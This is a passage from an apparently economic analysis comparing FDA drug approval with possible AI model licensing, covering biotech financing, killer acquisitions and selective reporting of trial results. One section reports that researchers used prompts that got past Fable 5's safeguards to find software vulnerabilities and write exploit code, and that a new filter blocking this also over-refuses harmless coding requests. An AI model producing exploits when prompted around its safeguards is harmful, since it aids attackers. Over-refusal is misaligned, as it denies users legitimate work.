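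Rising share prices do not show that investors had stopped worrying about the FDA, because interest rates were also falling. The Federal Reserve cut rates by a total of 0.75 percentage points between September and December 2025. If the cost of capital for Lo's drug project fell by the same amount, from 10% to 9.25%, the project's expected value would rise from $37 million to $62 million. The project would then still be worth $37 million if its chance of approval fell from 5% to about 4.5%. Lower rates could therefore have hidden the full cost to investors of a regulator that reversed itself one time in ten.

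Acquisitions also raised biotech share prices, because investors see companies similar to the one being bought as the next targets. In October 2025 Novartis agreed to pay about $12 billion for Avidity Biosciences, which develops treatments for rare muscle diseases. The deal is also evidence against the idea that investors had abandoned rare diseases, although a buyer as large as Novartis can absorb a rejection that would ruin a small firm.

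A better test would compare groups before and after a change, as Rogers did with devices. One group would be rare-disease companies whose products go to the biologics centre, and the other would be similar companies that deal with the drug centre. Interest rates affect both, so a funding gap that opened after a reversal would point to the regulator. Share prices on the days when companies announced a reversal would give a second estimate, particularly if the shares of other firms with the same trial design also fell. On current evidence, FDA turbulence probably moved money away from small trials and gene therapies but did not stop the sector from recovering.

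### The restrictions on AI models in 2026

The American government has no licensing scheme for AI, and the June 2 executive order states that its voluntary scheme should not be read as one. Yet within a month, officials had stopped the sale of one developer's newest models and limited the launch of another's.

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for selected partners working on cyber defence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) puts the government's order at 5:21pm on June 12. The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

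The legal basis was export control law, which restricts sales of sensitive technology abroad. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the letter, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known US action of its kind under these powers. Anthropic had tested Fable 5's safeguards with the US government in the weeks before launch, and says the letter contained no details of the security concern.

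Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had used prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and led it to find software vulnerabilities, and in one case to write code that exploited one. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the order.

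Most of this detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the finding look minor. David Sacks gave a different account at the time, saying the company had "refused to fix" an easily resolved problem.

OpenAI's case was milder. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, had asked the company to restrict GPT-5.6. This was the government's first such request before a launch. The next day, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) confirmed that the company was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, whereas Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved around 20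 companies. The difference matters because choosing a product's customers gives the government more power than knowing who they are. OpenAI planned a general release within weeks and said it did not want the arrangement to become the "long-term default".

Anthropic was also in an older dispute with the government. In February, after the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using them. The Department of War then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court found in August that the government's actions were retaliatory, but that a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September.

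| Measure | What it restricted | Authority | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain label, after February | Anthropic's models in defence work | Department of War designation | Upheld on appeal in September; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |
| Commerce Department letter, June 12 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export control law | Lifted June 30 |
| White House request, June | GPT-5.6 | None cited; OpenAI agreed | From June 26, with no end date announced |

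### The missing measure of the cost

No published measurement isolates what the June restrictions cost either company. The best revenue figures are Anthropic's yearly rates of $47 billion in mid-May and $65 billion at the end of July. *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, a Weiss Ratings investment newsletter, points out that these are too far apart in time to isolate the effect of a 19-day suspension. Customers had used Fable 5 for only three days when it was suspended, so few could have come to depend on it. A suspension six months after launch would probably have done more damage.

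Growth did slow afterwards. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, and calls that weak by the company's standards. He attributes the slowdown to strong rival models, seasonal demand and customers' dislike of Fable 5's data rules, and does not list the suspension. Those rules, which Anthropic adopted before the government acted, require it to keep customers' data for 30 days to detect misuse.

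Anthropic was not yet publicly traded in June, so the nearest thing to a share price was a contract on a cryptocurrency exchange that tracked the company's expected value. The contract fell about 4% to $1,627 in the minutes after the news. By the time Oninvest reported on it, after June 17, it had recovered to about $1,711. Traders had only about $8.6 million at stake in the contract, according to Feedbagel's *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown*, so its price shows little about what large investors thought.

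In theory, a rare and severe event mostly widens the range of outcomes, and one firm's forecasts fit this pattern. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compared the firm's predictions from before and after the order. Anthropic's expected value and stock market listing date barely moved, but the low end of the range for its value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, and the chance of a listing by late May 2027 fell from about 88% to 78%. After the government lifted the controls, the low end recovered to about $720 billion. Anthropic priced its shares on November 18, about four weeks earlier than the central forecast.

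The clearest commercial loss came from the older dispute. Fortune (2026) reported that the Department of War said in June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. In its share-sale documents, Anthropic told investors that the conflict could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported similar warnings of lost revenue and disruption. Companies list nearly every conceivable risk in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are not evidence that the losses have happened.

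### Whether a written rule would cost less

The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argues that the June episode amounted to a disguised licensing system, and that a formal one would have been better. It says a law would require officials to give public reasons, allow developers to appeal, and have Congress define what the regulator may do. In June Anthropic had to negotiate in private over evidence it had received only verbally. Cato also opposes drug-style approval, but considers it the less bad option. Anthropic, which supports binding rules, also asked for a process set out in law.

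The example model shows when a written rule would be cheaper for a developer. A 19-day suspension would cost the developer about $317 million in sales, or about $63 million if customers fell back on an older model that earned $400 million a month. For a developer with no older model, the table compares a one-month review with no review and a one-in-four chance of such a suspension.

| System | Average cost to the developer |
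|---|---|
| Written one-month review, and rivals wait too | $58 million |
| No review, one-in-four chance that officials suspend this model alone for 19 days | $79 million |
| Written one-month review, and rivals keep moving | $500 million |

The written rule is cheaper if it delays every developer equally. If it doesn't, discretion costs less on average unless suspensions are common or long. With the same one-in-four chance, a suspension would have to last four months to cost as much on average as the most expensive review in the table.

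Average lost sales don't include the cost of being unable to plan. A developer can arrange its cash, data centres and customer contracts around a known 30-day wait, but not around an order that takes effect the same evening. Anthropic could keep selling its other models during the suspension, but a new company with one product and large bills would have had no income. Informal discretion therefore probably costs investors in small developers more than a written rule would, while for the largest developers either could cost more.

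The FDA's record suggests that a law alone would not give investors much certainty. The FDA has a statute, deadlines, formal advice meetings and an appeal process, but drug sponsors still reported reversals when officials changed. An AI regulator created by law would start with far less settled science, so its decisions would depend even more on who was in charge.

Regulators cannot avoid using some judgement in the early years. Anthropic itself says that AI developers have no agreed way to rate how serious a bypass of a model's safeguards is, and that governments have no agreed standard for when to act. It is now drafting such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Legislators writing a law in 2025 would have had to guess at both. A detailed statute might also have stopped officials from acting within three days of a launch, a serious fault if the danger had been as great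 as they feared.

This argument justifies discretion over what counts as dangerous, but it does less to justify acting without written reasons. The government could have sent Anthropic a private account of the evidence on the day of the order, and engineers could have started on the right problem sooner. Officials might reply that in a real emergency even a day of drafting is too long, but they could still be required to send the company a written account within a few days.

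### Signs to watch

An investor or legislator can follow regulator risk through events that anyone can count.

| Sign | In drugs | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed advice | The FDA rejects a trial design it had accepted | Officials restrict a model that government testers had already examined |
| Missing staff | Vacancies and acting heads at the FDA | Too few government testers for the number of new models |
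| Exceptions | Vouchers that let chosen firms skip the queue | Requests or orders outside the published scheme |
| Unequal treatment | Similar evidence, different decisions | One developer's model suspended while rivals with the same ability keep selling |
| Precautions by firms | Sponsors run trials that nobody required | Customers ask for contract terms covering a government shutdown |

Reversals are the most useful of these because they come closest to a direct count of the risk. The best measure would be the share of sponsors who followed the agency's advice, met their endpoints and were still refused. Companies publicise the reversals that hurt them and rarely mention the advice that held, so the count needs to cover both. The FDA now publishes its rejection letters, which makes part of this count possible for drugs. The June directive to Anthropic shows why this is difficult for AI,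 since the letter did not explain the decision.

Staff vacancies are easier to count but are a weaker guide. The FDA kept to its deadlines with more than 1,000 jobs open, so understaffing matters mainly when it coincides with reversals or slower answers to sponsors. In AI, Anthropic is now listed and has a market share price, which it did not have in June. If the government suspends another model, analysts can compare the change in Anthropic's share price with changes at other technology companies on the same day and estimate the cost directly.

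## Predicting how firms organise and who funds them

A refusal or a long delay does far more damage to a firm with one product than to a firm with ten. Drug developers have responded by dividing the work. Small firms take one or two candidates through the early trials, and large firms with trial experience buy or share the ones that succeed. Licensing could push AI development toward a similar division, or leave the field to companies that are already large.

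### How drug firms divide the work

Approval costs were not the only cause of this division. *Reactive Outsourcing of Technological Innovations* (Hermosilla, 2018) explains that large drug companies did most of their own discovery until the 1980s, because finding a drug meant searching private libraries of earlier chemical experiments. Biologists then learned to design compounds directly, so academic scientists backed by venture capital could start firms without a library. By then, Congress had been requiring proof of effectiveness for about 20 years.

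Approval costs help explain when small firms bring in a partner. In *Productivity in pharmaceutical–biotechnology R&D*, Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira (2005) followed about 1,900 compounds at more than 900 firms from 1988 to 2000, counting a drug once for each disease it targeted. Among projects that began at firms with three or fewer drugs, 49% had a partner in Phase I, 63% in Phase II and 70% in Phase III. In Phase III, the 22 largest firms took on almost as many partnered projects as the other 900 or so combined.

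A small firm would have to raise the money for Phase III from investors who charge it more than they charge a large company. Large companies have their own reasons to make acquisitions. *The Impact of Acquisitions in the Biotechnology Sector on R&D Productivity* (2022) cites research finding that in the 1990s, drug companies with expiring patents and weak research were more likely to merge with or acquire other firms.

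### Firms that will not drop their only drug

A firm with only one drug has little incentive to judge that drug honestly. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, tested this on 235 cancer drug candidates that listed firms put into trials between 1990 and 2002. They called a firm "early-stage" if its revenue was no more than $30 million a year, and "mature" otherwise. They also split the early-stage firms by whether they had less or more than $30 million in cash.

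| | Mature firms | All early-stage firms | Early-stage, less cash | Early-stage, more cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates in Phase I | 139 | 96 | 55 | 41 |
| Moved to Phase II within two years | 45.3% | 61.4% | 50.9% | 75.6% |
| Of those, moved to Phase III within three years | 34.9% | 13.6% | 25.0% | 3.2% |
| Share of all candidates that got through both steps | 15.8% | 8.3% | 12.7% | 2.4% |

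The early-stage firms moved more candidates into Phase II and got worse results there. Tumours shrank in 6% of their patients, and in 4% at the early-stage firms with more cash, compared with 12% at mature firms. The cash-rich firms took 31 candidates into Phase II but only one of those into Phase III. These numbers are so small that two or three more successes would have changed the results substantially, but the direction is the same on every measure.

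Guedj and Scharfstein explain the pattern with a simple rule. Shareholders gain from a Phase II trial if

*p × X − I ≥ A*

where *p* is the chance that the trial succeeds, *X* is the value of the drug if it does, *I* is the cost of the trial and *A* is what the firm could get for the drug by stopping now. Managers of a firm with one drug also gain something personally from carrying on, because their jobs and much of their expertise depend on it. Call this gain *b*. They go ahead if

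*p × X − I + b ≥ A*

Suppose success would be worth $100 million, the trial costs $21 million and the drug has no resale value. Shareholders should want at least a 21% chance of success. If continuing is worth an extra $10 million to the managers, they will accept a chance as low as 11%. At a 15% chance, the trial goes ahead and shareholders lose $6 million on average.

Cash matters because managers can spend it without anyone's approval. A firm with $2 million in the bank would have to raise $19 million from new investors, who could expect at most $15 million back, so it could not run the trial. A firm with $20 million would need only $1 million more. In a mature company, senior managers choose among many drugs and have no special attachment to any one, so *b* has little effect on their decision.

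Guedj and Scharfstein found little sign that small firms were instead taking bigger gambles with larger payoffs. The early-stage firms' candidates were no more novel than mature firms', and the seven drugs they launched earned an average of $12.7 million in their first year, against $99.7 million for mature firms' drugs. Early-stage firms had partners for 62.5% of their candidates, and they moved those into Phase II about as often as their unpartnered ones.

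### Whether large firms simply run trials better

Reluctance to drop candidates cannot explain the whole gap. If the early-stage firms had started with equally good candidates and dropped fewer of them, at least as large a share should have reached Phase III, but the share was about half as large. Their candidates or their trials must have been worse, or they ran short of money for the next phase.

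Danzon and colleagues argue that experience improves a firm's chances in trials. In their data, a firm that had taken one earlier drug into Phase III had a 51% chance of completing the phase with its next one, compared with 81% for a firm that had taken 30. Experience made almost no difference in Phase I, where trials are small and simple. The effect of experience also faded once they allowed for fixed differences among the 22 largest firms. Some companies may just be good at trials, regardless of experience.

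Projects with a partner were also 9 percentage points more likely to complete Phase II and 14 points more likely to complete Phase III. The partner may have improved the trials or picked the better drugs.

Arora, Gambardella and colleagues (2009), in *A Breath of Fresh Air*, tried to separate a firm's standards from the quality of its drugs, using 3,311 projects that entered laboratory and animal testing in the United States between 1980 and 1994. Established drug companies required roughly a 13% chance of approval before starting human trials, while biotech firms founded after 1988 accepted about 3%. Despite this lower threshold, the young biotech firms took only 30% of their projects into human trials, against 57% for the established companies, so their drugs must have been weaker. Older biotech firms were much more like the established companies. The difference in standards between older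 and younger biotech firms is only weakly significant, but the estimates suggest that small firms had lower standards as well as weaker drugs.

Large companies can develop the same reluctance to drop weak drugs if they reward managers for advancing them. In *Firm Boundaries and Incentives*, Da Rin, Larson and Testoni (2025) found that 14% of the drug companies they studied tied managers' pay to research goals in 2000, and 69% did in 2020. Where companies rewarded managers for moving drugs to the next phase, more weak in-house drugs reached Phase II and failed there. Drugs that the same companies had bought from outside did not show this effect, probably because buyers examine a drug closely before paying for it. Similarly, Guenzel and Liu report that firms became more likely to advance a drug after its trial ran unexpectedly late or over budget, which is the opposite of what a cautious investor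 would want.

If experience is the main explanation, AI licensing favours developers that have already been through several reviews. If reluctance is the main explanation, a regulator's power to refuse a licence does the most good at a company with only one model to sell.

### Deals made under pressure

Small firms often sell rights because they need the money, and the terms depend on how badly they need it. In 1998, American biotech companies raised $6.2 billion from partnerships with drug companies, three times what they raised by selling shares. *The Control of Strategic Alliances* (Merges and Lerner, 1997) examined 200 such contracts and found that the small firm kept more control over the project when its finances were healthier.

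*Do equity financing cycles matter* (Lerner, Shane and Tsai, 2003) examines 200 agreements that biotech firms signed between 1980 and 1995. When small firms could not raise money on the stock market, they relied more on partners and were more likely to give them most of the control. Those agreements were significantly less successful than others, and the parties were more likely to renegotiate them if the market recovered. In an earlier version, Lerner and Tsai (2000) trace the poor results to deals signed when financing was scarce that gave the large partner most of the control. A scientist who no longer decides how to develop a drug may put less effort into it. Weaker firms may also have had weaker drugs to sell in those years, but that would not explain why the parties later renegotiated.

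Large firms can also be desperate for deals. After Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib failed in Phase III in 2006, its chief executive promised more deals, and five months later the company announced one for another heart drug. Hermosilla studied 20 of the largest drug companies from 2001 to 2015 to see how common this was. Among companies that reacted to a Phase III failure, the chance of buying rights to a drug within a year rose by about eight percentage points, to almost 50% above the usual rate.

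The drugs they bought did worse. In Hermosilla's 2018 estimates, where the effect was clear, developers were about 15% more likely to abandon them. The study was later retitled *Rushed Innovation*. In a 2020 ACRP summary for people who run trials, *Negative Shocks May Hit Twice in Pharmaceutical Development*, Hermosilla says such drugs are about 10% less likely to reach the market. A company normally screens 80 to 100 firms to find one or two candidates, then can spend a year or more on checks and negotiation. A buyer in a hurry can skip some of that work. It may also knowingly accept a riskier drug to fill a gap in its plans, which would produce the same figures without any carelessness.

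### Buying a project to stop it

A large firm can also buy a drug with no intention of selling it. Questcor had a monopoly on Acthar, a treatment for infantile spasms and other rare conditions. In 2013 it bought the American rights to Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, and did not develop it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, argued that Questcor had acted to protect its monopoly.

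*Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) looked for this behaviour in more than 16,000 drug projects at over 4,000 companies. It counted a purchase as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug for the same kind of disease that worked in the same way. Buyers were 23.4% less likely to continue developing overlapping drugs than other drugs they bought. The difference appeared mainly where there were few other competitors and where the buyer's patent had years left to run, because a new rival would have cost the buyer most in those cases.

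Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions, or 46 to 63 a year, were of this kind. Purchases of overlapping firms also clustered just below the price at which buyers had to notify the FTC. Only 22% of the target's inventors ended up working for the buyer, which suggests that buyers were not after the staff. The pattern also held for targets with a single drug, so buyers were not just keeping the best of several projects.

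An approval requirement probably makes it easier for incumbents to buy rivals and stop their projects. A new drug spends about seven years in human trials and review, so an incumbent has plenty of time to notice a rival and buy it. Stopping the project also saves the cost of the remaining trials. The overall harm is uncertain because some founders start firms in the hope that a large company will buy them. Cunningham and colleagues accept that these purchases may encourage new projects as well as end existing ones.

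Later work has found fewer suspicious deals. For the European Commission's *Ex-post evaluation* (2024), the consultancy Lear reviewed 6,315 drug-industry deals from 2014 to 2018, including rights deals and research partnerships. It found public information on 3,193 and a close overlap between projects in 240. Summaries of the study differ on how many deals ended an overlapping project and how many may have deserved scrutiny. Simmons & Simmons' *Commission study on Killer Acquisitions in Pharma* counts 183 deals that involved or led to the end of an overlapping project, and 92 that the study singled out. Cuatrecasas' *"Killer acquisitions" study of the EC* gives 92 as the number followed by a discontinuation. MLex's *Killer acquisition concerns highlighted by EU study of pharma sector* (2024) reports that 89 may have deserved scrutiny, under 3% of the deals with public information.

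Even 89 may be too many, because most drugs fail anyway. On Chancellor's figures, 72% of drugs in Phase II go no further. If a company has two of them and their results are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one will stop. A count of abandoned projects is therefore weak evidence of motive, and Cunningham and colleagues' comparison with other acquired drugs is better evidence. A company with two similar drugs also has an innocent reason to keep only the better one. *Killing Innovation*, a law review article, argues that overlapping deals have enough neutral or even pro-competitive motives that closer review would raise costs for everyone and probably miss killer acquisitions. The law firm Freshfields, in *The Dark Side of the Moon*, reads the European study as finding no conclusive evidence.

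### One review, two developers

Suppose two developers each submit a new model for a three-month review while rivals keep releasing better ones. The newcomer has nothing else to sell, so it loses three months of sales, worth $1.5 billion. The incumbent has an older model that still earns $300 million a month, so it loses only the extra $200 million a month that the new model would have brought in, or $0.6 billion over the three months.

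| Three-month review | Newcomer's loss | Incumbent's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals keep moving, approval certain | $1.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Rivals keep moving, 20% chance of refusal | $2.2 billion | $0.88 billion |

The second row assumes that the older model could keep earning $300 million a month for the full ten months. If every developer had to wait, the newcomer would lose only about $0.17 billion, because its income would arrive late. The incumbent could gain, since it would collect $0.9 billion from its older model while no new competitor appeared, although its later models would also be delayed.

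The review also increases the share of the company a newcomer has to give investors. Investors who put up $2 billion and want only to break even on average need 40% of the example model's $5 billion in sales. The three-month review raises that to 57%, and adding a 20% chance of refusal raises it to 71%. In practice investors would also want a profit, and the newcomer would need more money to pay its staff during the wait, so its founders could easily lose control before they had sold anything.

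A smaller loss does not give the incumbent more reason to build a new model. If its older model could still earn $300 million a month for ten months, the new one would add only $2 billion in sales, which is what it costs. A newcomer building the same model would gain $3 billion. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962, and it also explains why a drug company might buy a rival to stop it. Incumbents build new models mainly because they expect competitors to take the old one's customers. A licence that kept newcomers out would weaken that pressure.

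### How AI developers are funded

AI developers raise far more money than any biotech firm, and from far fewer sources. Much of it comes from the income of large technology companies. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports that, by Bloomberg's count, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending by late October. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026) reports that Amazon alone plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026. The newcomer's $1.5 billion loss would equal about two and a half days of that spending.

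Developers without a parent company of that size depend on a few very large private funding rounds. In March 2025 OpenAI announced a $40 billion round, about 15 times what Moderna had raised before it listed. OpenAI has the sales of an incumbent but still depends on outside money, as a biotech firm does. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) gives an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter. Losing another $0.6 billion to a review would add about 6% to a quarterly loss of that size.

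The large companies also borrow. Alphabet and Meta now spend more cash than they take in, according to The Next Web, and Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025. Lenders rarely finance drug candidates, but they can finance a data centre because its owner can rent the computers to someone else if the regulator refuses to license one model. A rule that slowed every developer would worry lenders more, since it could reduce demand for all the computers.

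Some large companies both invest in a smaller developer and supply it, much as a drug company does in a rights deal. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive supplier of computing. In October 2025, when investors were eager to fund OpenAI, the two companies renegotiated, and Microsoft gave up what remained of its first claim on supplying that computing. This matches what Lerner and colleagues found in biotech, though it is a single case. A slump would test the other half of their finding. AI shares fell sharply in November 2026, partly because of investors' doubts about financing, Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*. If money stays scarce, developers that need it will probably have to give their partners more control.

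### Which patterns would appear in AI

The incumbent's advantage is the effect most likely to recur, because it comes from the newcomer having nothing else to sell and doesn't depend on any special feature of drugs. Experience would probably add to it, since a developer that returns to the regulator every ten months would soon know what the reviewers want. Rogers found that when the FDA relaxed its rules, the device firms with the least experience of the agency responded most. The advantage would be much smaller if the law held back all developers equally, because the newcomer's loss would then fall by almost nine-tenths.

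An AI developer with one model would also be reluctant to withhold it, though for a slightly different reason than a drug firm. A drug firm that stops after Phase I saves the cost of the later trials, so its shareholders often want to stop when its managers do not. An AI developer has already spent its $2 billion by the time it can test the finished model, so its shareholders and managers would both want to release it.

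Suppose tests show a 30% chance that the example model will cause an accident that costs its developer $10 billion, an expected cost of $3 billion. The incumbent would withhold the model, because it would lose only $2 billion in sales by continuing to sell its older one. The newcomer would release it, because it would otherwise give up $5 billion in sales. The newcomer might not count the full $3 billion, because a company with few assets would go bankrupt long before paying $10 billion. OpenAI had several other models on sale when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. A company with only one model would have found that decision much harder and had more reason to present its test results favourably.

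Newcomers would therefore be likely to sell themselves, or the rights to their work, before a review. Large AI companies already buy out smaller ones without any licensing law. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the developer Inflection, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for rights to its models. To measure the effect of a licence, an analyst would have to count how many more such deals came after the law, and how many came in the months just before a model's review. The drug evidence suggests that deals made in those months would go badly more often, because the seller would be short of cash and the buyer would have little time for checks.

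Buyers of AI developers would have less reason than drug companies to shelve what they bought. A drug company that buys a rival's project and stops it avoids most of the trial costs, but the buyer of a finished model saves almost nothing by discarding it. Several companies also sell comparable frontier models, and Cunningham and colleagues found that buyers shelved rival projects mainly where competition was weak. Shelving would become more likely if licensing reduced the field to two or three developers. An incumbent might also buy a small developer that had not yet trained a large model and move its staff to other work, which would be hard to tell apart from ordinary hiring.

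A market of small specialist firms like biotech's looks unlikely for frontier models themselves. The example model costs $2 billion, enough to take 50 compounds to the end of Phase II at about $40 million each. Investors would have to commit almost all of that $2 billion before the first official decision, so they could not drop failures early as they do in biotech.

Small firms could do cheaper work, such as trying out new training methods on small models and selling the successful ones to a large developer. Patents make this kind of trade possible in drugs. Arora and colleagues found no sign that drug firms sold their worst compounds and kept the best. They suggest this is partly because a patent lets the seller show a buyer the evidence without fear of being copied. A training method is much harder to protect, so a large developer that has seen how it works may not need to pay for it,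 and may prefer to hire the inventors.

Other specialists could adapt published models for particular uses, such as reading medical scans. Their survival would depend on whether each adapted model needed its own licence. If so, a firm that earns $20 million a year from one could not afford a review designed for a $2 billion model, and would have to sell itself to a larger company or close.

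## Checking whether results are reported honestly

The sponsor of a drug trial also writes the report on it, and a firm with nothing else to sell has the strongest reason to make that report look good. It can mislead in four ways. It can invent data, for instance by recording patients who never took the drug. It can change the analysis after seeing the results, perhaps by promoting an outcome that went well to the main endpoint. It can leave out trials that went badly. Or it can give the regulator the full story and tell investors a better one. (A firm that honestly reports a poorly chosen endpoint is a separate problem.)

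Invented data are the hardest to spot from outside because a made-up result looks like any other in a table, so FDA inspectors have to check for them. The other three acts leave a difference between two documents, such as the trial's plan and its published report, so researchers who can get both documents can detect them.

### What a good result is worth

Based on Chancellor's success rates, a drug entering Phase III has about a 50% chance of reaching the market. If the trial succeeds, the chance rises to 92%, and if it fails, the drug is worth almost nothing. If we ignore cash and remaining costs, a firm worth $100 million with this as its only drug would be worth $182 million after a successful trial. For a company with ten such drugs, the same trial would raise its value by 8% or lower it by 10%.

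Economists measure these stakes with event studies, which compare a share's movement on the day of an announcement with the movement expected from the wider market. In *The reaction of sponsor stock prices to clinical trial outcomes*, Singh, Rocafort and colleagues (2022) did this for 13,807 trials. The size of the reaction depended more on whether the sponsor was an early-stage biotech firm or a large drug company than on the disease, the trial's phase or even its outcome.

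Event studies understate a sponsor's temptation to describe an ambiguous trial favorably. Investors have usually guessed part of the result, so the share price moves only on the surprise. The sponsor compares the price after good news with the price after bad news, and that gap is wider than the movement after either announcement.

### What the trial registry shows

Trials usually report a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the drug had no effect. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%. If sponsors often nudged weak results across that threshold, unusually many p-values would be just below 5%.

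Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, looked for this pattern in ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public trial registry. In 12,621 p-values for the main endpoints of 4,977 Phase II and Phase III drug trials, they found no bunching just past the threshold for statistical significance, although earlier studies had found it in academic journals. The check is easy to get wrong. Colgate-Palmolive had reported a p-value of exactly 0.05 for 137 of its 150 results, probably meaning "0.05 or less", and including them would have created a large false spike.

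In small companies' Phase III trials, however, the number of results jumped at the threshold for statistical significance and stayed high beyond it. This suggests that some results below the threshold never reached the registry, since nudging results over it would produce only a narrow spike. The jump did not appear for secondary outcomes, which matter much less for approval.

Company trials also had a much higher share of significant results in Phase III (70.6%) than in Phase II (45.7%), while the share in trials run by universities and government bodies was about 35% in both phases. Much of the companies' increase has an innocent cause called selective continuation, in which companies take mainly their promising drugs into Phase III.

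Suppose 40 of a company's 100 Phase II trials give significant results. The company continues with half of those 40 drugs and a tenth of the other 60, so 26 drugs enter Phase III. If every drug performs as it did before, 20 of the 26 Phase III trials, or 77%, will be significant without the company hiding any results. A less selective company that continues with half of the drugs that had significant results and 40% of the rest should get only 45%.

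Adda and colleagues estimated how much of the rise this explains. They matched Phase II trials to later trials of the same drug for the same condition, and calculated how likely companies were to continue after a given result. They then predicted Phase III results, assuming the drugs kept performing as they had in Phase II.

| | Ten largest drug companies | Smaller companies |
|---|---|---|
| Phase II results followed by a Phase III trial | 24.6% | 34.4% |
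| Rise in significant results from Phase II to Phase III | 21.9 points | 25.8 points |
| Part that selective continuation explains | 18.5 points | 7.4 points |
| Part left unexplained | 3.4 points, within chance | 18.4 points |

The contrast held across 56 ways of dividing large companies from small ones. Selective continuation explained 57% to 101% of the rise for large companies and 19% to 44% for small ones.

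The prediction assumes that a drug does as well in Phase III as in a similar Phase II trial. Phase III trials are bigger, so a real effect is more likely to reach significance, and part of the unexplained rise may not come from dishonest reporting. But bigger trials would also have raised the large companies' results, which show almost no unexplained rise. Small firms are also known to continue developing weak drugs, which should have given them fewer Phase III successes.

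The most likely explanation is that small companies leave out bad results more often. Adda and colleagues cite a separate finding that larger sponsors comply better with the registry's reporting rules, and suggest that small firms have less reputation to lose. They call their findings exploratory, and it is impossible to tell from the registry why a particular result is missing.

### Antidepressants in journals and in FDA files

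The FDA's files allow a more direct check. A company must give the agency the results of all its Phase II and Phase III trials of a new drug, but it can choose which results to send to a medical journal. The agency also receives the plan for each trial before the trial starts.

In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the journal articles about them. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review, summarises their findings. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and companies published 37 of those. Of the other 36, companies left 22 unpublished and published 11 in a way that made the result look positive. In the journals, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA judged 51% of all 74 trials positive.

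*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis with four newer drugs. The table gives each drug group's effect as the difference between drug and placebo, measured in standard deviations of patients' scores.

| | Older drugs (approved 1987–2002) | Newer drugs (approved 2008–2013) |
|---|---|---|
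| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Negative trials that journals reported accurately | 11% | 47% |
| Effect according to the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect according to journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

In one of the newer cases, a company changed its analysis after two trials of desvenlafaxine each failed on its main endpoint. The company published the trials in a single article that combined their results and used a different method of allowing for patients who had dropped out. The combined result was significant, and the article's summary featured it. The two separate failures appeared on the fifth page of the results. When Turner and colleagues combined the trials using the FDA's original figures, the effect was small and could easily have been chance.

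*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* examined 105 antidepressant trials and found ten negative ones that companies had published as positive by omitting unfavourable outcomes or swapping main and secondary ones. Readers could detect the changes only by comparing the articles with the FDA's reviews.

The improvement among newer drugs is encouraging but based on few cases. Five of the six newer trials that companies never published tested one drug, vilazodone. When Turner and colleagues counted only the doses the FDA had clearly approved, the gap between journals and FDA files disappeared. They found no selective reporting for the two newest drugs. New registration rules may explain the improvement, but so may lawsuits and the publicity that followed the first study.

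### Results before and after registration

Registration means publicly recording a trial's plan, including its main endpoint, before the trial begins. The American registry opened in 2000. Leading medical journals announced in 2004 that they would publish only registered trials, and a 2007 law required companies to register trials and report basic results, but compliance has been patchy. *Registration of published randomized trials* estimated that the share of published trials with a registration rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015. Turner and colleagues report that by 2022 the government had left uncollected more than $5 billion in possible fines for late reporting.

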